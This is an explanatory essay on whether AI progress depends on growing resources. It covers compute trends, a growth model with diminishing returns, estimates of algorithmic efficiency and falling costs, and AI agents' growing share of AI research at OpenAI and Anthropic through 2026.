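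In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, large companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other milestone systems of the time. Sevilla and colleagues presume that bigger corporate budgets made this possible. Compute for these large models then doubled only about every ten months, more slowly than for other systems, although the difference may be noise because the sample has only 16 large models. Corporate money seems to have raised the level of compute but not its growth rate.

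Other analysts had estimated very different growth rates. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Lyzhov found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to treating the large corporate models and all the others as one trend.

### A model of research and resources

Economists who study growth have a standard equation for how research turns into better technology:

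growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI training methods, and R is the research input, such as researchers and their computers. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research at one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as technology improves. If β is zero, a constant research input would keep technology growing at a constant rate.

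When β is positive, A can grow at a steady rate only if rising research input exactly offsets the rising difficulty. λ times the growth rate of R must then equal β times the growth rate of A, so A grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of R.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 and β is 2. If resources grow by 20% a year, technology improves by 10% a year. The table uses continuous compounding to show how fast technology improves after resources suddenly double, depending on how resources then change.

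| Years after the doubling | Growth of A if resources keep growing by 20% a year | Growth of A if resources stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 10.1% | 2.2% |

The doubling of resources speeds up progress only temporarily. If resources keep growing, the improvement rate gradually returns to 10%, and technology ends up about 41% better than it would otherwise have been. If they stop growing, within two and a half years progress is slower than it was before the doubling.

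Roser emphasises the level of resources, writing that the field "now has much larger resources at its disposal". In this model, technology keeps improving even with constant resources, so a higher level is enough for his weaker forecast, that AI will become more powerful. His stronger forecast of rapid progress over decades requires resources to keep growing, unless β is close to zero. He expects the number of researchers to rise, but he doesn't make the forecast conditional on it.

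### Evidence on diminishing returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) reports that β is positive in many fields, meaning that further progress takes more research effort. In its best-known example, computer chips, density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

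These findings are a reason not to assume that a large research budget will keep producing progress at the same rate. They do not imply that AI must slow down, since the chip industry kept up its pace for decades by adding researchers. AI may also have a smaller β than other fields, or a larger λ.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses how to estimate this for AI using r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. When growth is steady, r equals λ/β in the equation above.

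The value of r is especially important if AI systems take over AI research. Suppose they do all of it with a fixed amount of hardware, and every improvement in their software raises research input proportionally. R is then proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Measuring r is difficult because some methods work better at larger scales. In Davidson's invented example, a new model design saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If a developer discovers the design and then buys more chips, part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from the chips. In another invented example, a measured gain of about threefold in a year could shrink to 2.5-fold with compute held constant. He thinks the correction is small, but this depends on his guess about how companies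 measure progress.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a research input. Computing power has grown faster than the number of researchers, so r is lower when computing is given more weight relative to people. The case that AI escapes steep diminishing returns is plausible, but it lacks the long record of inputs and results that Bloom and colleagues had for chips.

### Compute, methods and falling costs

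Better methods could produce rapid progress even if spending on compute stopped growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models' results on different tests onto a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the analysis combines these scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. Ho and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year, so a developer could match the previous year's result with about a sixth of the compute. Sevilla's figure of 4.3-fold annual growth in compute covers an earlier period, but the comparison suggests that methods contribute at least as much as compute.

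Experiments on small models give a much lower figure. Patel and Han trained models using the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. They used at most 10^19 operations per model and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Their result therefore doesn't rule out faster gains at the largest companies.

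Patel and Han also argue that better designs may have helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. Very large runs can fail because the calculations become unstable or the chips run out of memory. If researchers had not solved such problems, developers would have spent the extra money on compute they couldn't use. That makes it hard to determine how much of the progress came from money and how much from better methods.

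The falling cost of using AI is easier to observe. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

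These costs depend on how companies set prices as well as on technology. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. Some of the decline in costs may also come from investors covering AI companies' losses. The figures measure only the cost of repeating an achievement, and reaching a new one may cost more each time.

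Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need compute to test new methods as well as to train the final model, so a model can take little compute to train even if the research behind it took a lot.

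Training compute could still be growing under Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 operations. The large corporate models in Sevilla's data had reached about 8 × 10^23 operations by early 2022. If their training compute doubled every ten months, it would have reached about 3 × 10^25 operations by mid-2026, well below the ceiling.

Outsiders can't tell how much AI progress comes from compute and how much from better methods while companies keep most of their figures private. On 7 December 2026, Our World in Data published *AI leaders say they want transparency*, in which Bachler, Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina call for AI companies to report the compute they use to train their models. They note that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. They want the figures because compute and methods face different limits. Chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so progress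 that depends on compute could slow down when they run short, while progress from better methods could continue with the same chips.

### AI systems in AI research

In 2023, Roser gave neural architecture search as an example of AI contributing to its own development. It automated one narrow step of research. By 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, were doing much more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had an automated "research intern". It could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

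In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Finishing more tasks does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many bottlenecks, and its staff still choose the priorities and judge the results. One bottleneck is compute for experiments. An agent can write the code for a test in minutes and then wait days for chips to run it.

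*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples research labour while compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If compute for experiments also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli's exponent for compute is more than twice the 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from US research firms, so money has a larger direct role in his model.

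Tadepalli applied the model to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities and risks. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. By his estimate, allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Neither estimate is easy to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

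If a company can buy chips and use them to run AI agents as additional researchers, investment can supply some of the "brainpower" in Roser's argument.

### Progress since March 2023

Roser's forecast of continued rapid progress has held so far, even though corporate investment fell by about half in real terms between 2021 and 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 during that decline, two weeks before the essay appeared. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020.

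Scores on that test then rose only slightly, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93%, and small gains near that ceiling don't necessarily mean that progress has slowed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining many tests. The best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

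Progress sped up soon after the lowest point in the investment series. One reason may be that the series misses much of the spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a surge in the computing power of AI chips sold in 2023, the year corporate investment reached its low. Since 2024, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The main resource for training AI was growing quickly even as deal totals fell, so the period is poor evidence that AI can advance rapidly without more resources.

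Figures from OpenAI point to another acceleration in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well 13 of the company's models, before reinforcement learning, predict text from its codebase. Prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Broader measures of capability have not accelerated nearly as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

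Capability can also improve while prediction error barely changes. Kaplan's data show nearly identical prediction errors for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains, but it uses compute as well as new methods, so these results don't separate the effect of more resources from that of better ideas.
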